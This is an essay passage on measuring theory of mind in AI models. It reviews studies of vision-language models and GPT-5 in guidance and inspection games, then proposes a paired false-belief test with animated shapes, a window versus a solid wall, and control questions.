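Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026), in *Belief Without Behavior*, gave AI systems a similar problem in a virtual room, but with human-like cues. One agent knew which of two boxes held a reward and had to guide or mislead another through movement, gaze, facial expression and speech. The eleven vision-language models, all fairly small and open, did badly. Most couldn't produce movements and glances that pointed consistently in one direction, and when they did, the other agent usually didn't respond appropriately. Some models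 kept choosing a box in the same position. The researchers' own program, which has a built-in theory-of-mind module, succeeded, so the task is possible.

Stronger models have done well in games that use only text. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models and people play an employee who decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, it also adapted to opponents of different sophistication and outperformed the human players. If GPT-5 did badly on the animated triangles, these results would be a reason to suspect the animation or the instructions before concluding that it can't reason about other agents.

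Earnings alone don't show how a player reached its decisions, so Sohail and colleagues also fitted mathematical models to the choices. The best fit to people's choices in the employee game was a model of a player who considers how the opponent will react to the player's own behaviour. A player can also earn more without predicting its opponent well. Gemini 2.0 Flash earned 14.2 points per round normally and 22.4 when it had to predict the employer's choice first, although its predictions were worse than chance. Groups that switched more often between working and shirking tended to earn more, so predicting first may have helped Gemini by making it vary its choices.

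### A test with a window

A new test could combine Surian and Geraci's chase with a control in which the shapes move identically. A triangle chases a disc until the disc hides in one of three boxes. The triangle then goes behind a wall, and while it is there, the disc moves to a second box. The triangle comes back out and stops equally far from all three boxes, and the clip ends. The system has to predict which box the triangle will go to.

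In one version, the wall has a window through which the triangle can see the disc hide in the second box, so the triangle should go to that box. In the other, the wall is solid, so the triangle should go to the first box. The shapes move identically in the two versions, so a system that uses only their movements must give the same answer for both.

A program would generate each pair with new shapes, colours and positions, so that a model couldn't have seen the clips before. The program would also record what the triangle has seen and what it is programmed to do next. As in Ying and colleagues' simulated clips, the correct answer would therefore not depend on an animator's account. Hanif and colleagues used a second program to check every answer in their clips, and it detected all 120 answers that they deliberately corrupted.

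The tester should score the clips in pairs and give credit only when both answers are right. A system that always chose the disc's current box would get half the clips right but none of the pairs. A system that guessed between the two boxes the disc had visited would get about 15 of 60 pairs right, and seldom more than 22.

Separate questions would check whether the system can follow the clip. *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?* (2025) lists four useful ones: which object moves, which of two moves faster, what an object is heading towards, and what path it takes. Two memory questions would ask where the disc hid first and where it is now. All six should be multiple-choice, like the main question, because Lee and colleagues' model contained the right information but couldn't choose the right answer. The tester should also show some systems only the last frame. The boxes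 are closed by then, so any system that still does well must be using an unintended clue.

People would answer the same questions after watching the same clips. If they don't treat the window and the solid wall differently, the designer needs to make the window clearer before testing any AI system. Both people and systems would also describe each clip before answering the questions. Human raters would score these descriptions without knowing whether a person or a system wrote them.

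Finally, the tester would block the triangle's view in new ways, such as by turning it away or moving it off the screen. The table shows what different results would suggest.

| Likely explanation | Movement and memory questions | Window | Solid wall | New ways of blocking the view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference from what the triangle saw | right | second box | first box | both clips in a pair right |
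| No distinction between the triangle's knowledge and the viewer's | right | second box | second box | one clip in a pair right |
| Repetition of a familiar false-belief story | right | first box | first box | one clip in a pair right |
| A learned rule about windows | right | second box | first box | no better than before the rule |
| Failure to perceive or report the movement | wrong | no consistent choice | no consistent choice | no consistent choice |

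Real results would be more mixed. A system might get 40 of the 60 pairs right when a wall blocked the triangle's view but only 25 when the triangle faced the other way, which would suggest that it understands some reasons for not seeing better than others. Even a system with a perfect score might only be following the rule that agents search where they last saw something. But the more ways of blocking the view a system can handle without practice, the less likely it is to have a separate rule for each.

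The descriptions would help interpret the other results. If a system got most pairs right but described only moving shapes, its low intentionality score would reflect how it describes things rather than an inability to account for what the triangle saw. If it wrote vivid stories about a deceived triangle but always predicted the disc's current box, the stories would be poor evidence that it could use the belief it had described.

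Many open models might have trouble with this test. On Hanif and colleagues' questions about what would happen if something in a clip were different, eight of the eleven models scored, after adjustment, within six points of what they would get by always giving the same answer. But the researchers asked for only a letter and turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could. Testers should therefore run the window test both with and without it. If a model got many more pairs right when it could reason first, it could evidently make the inference, but not readily.
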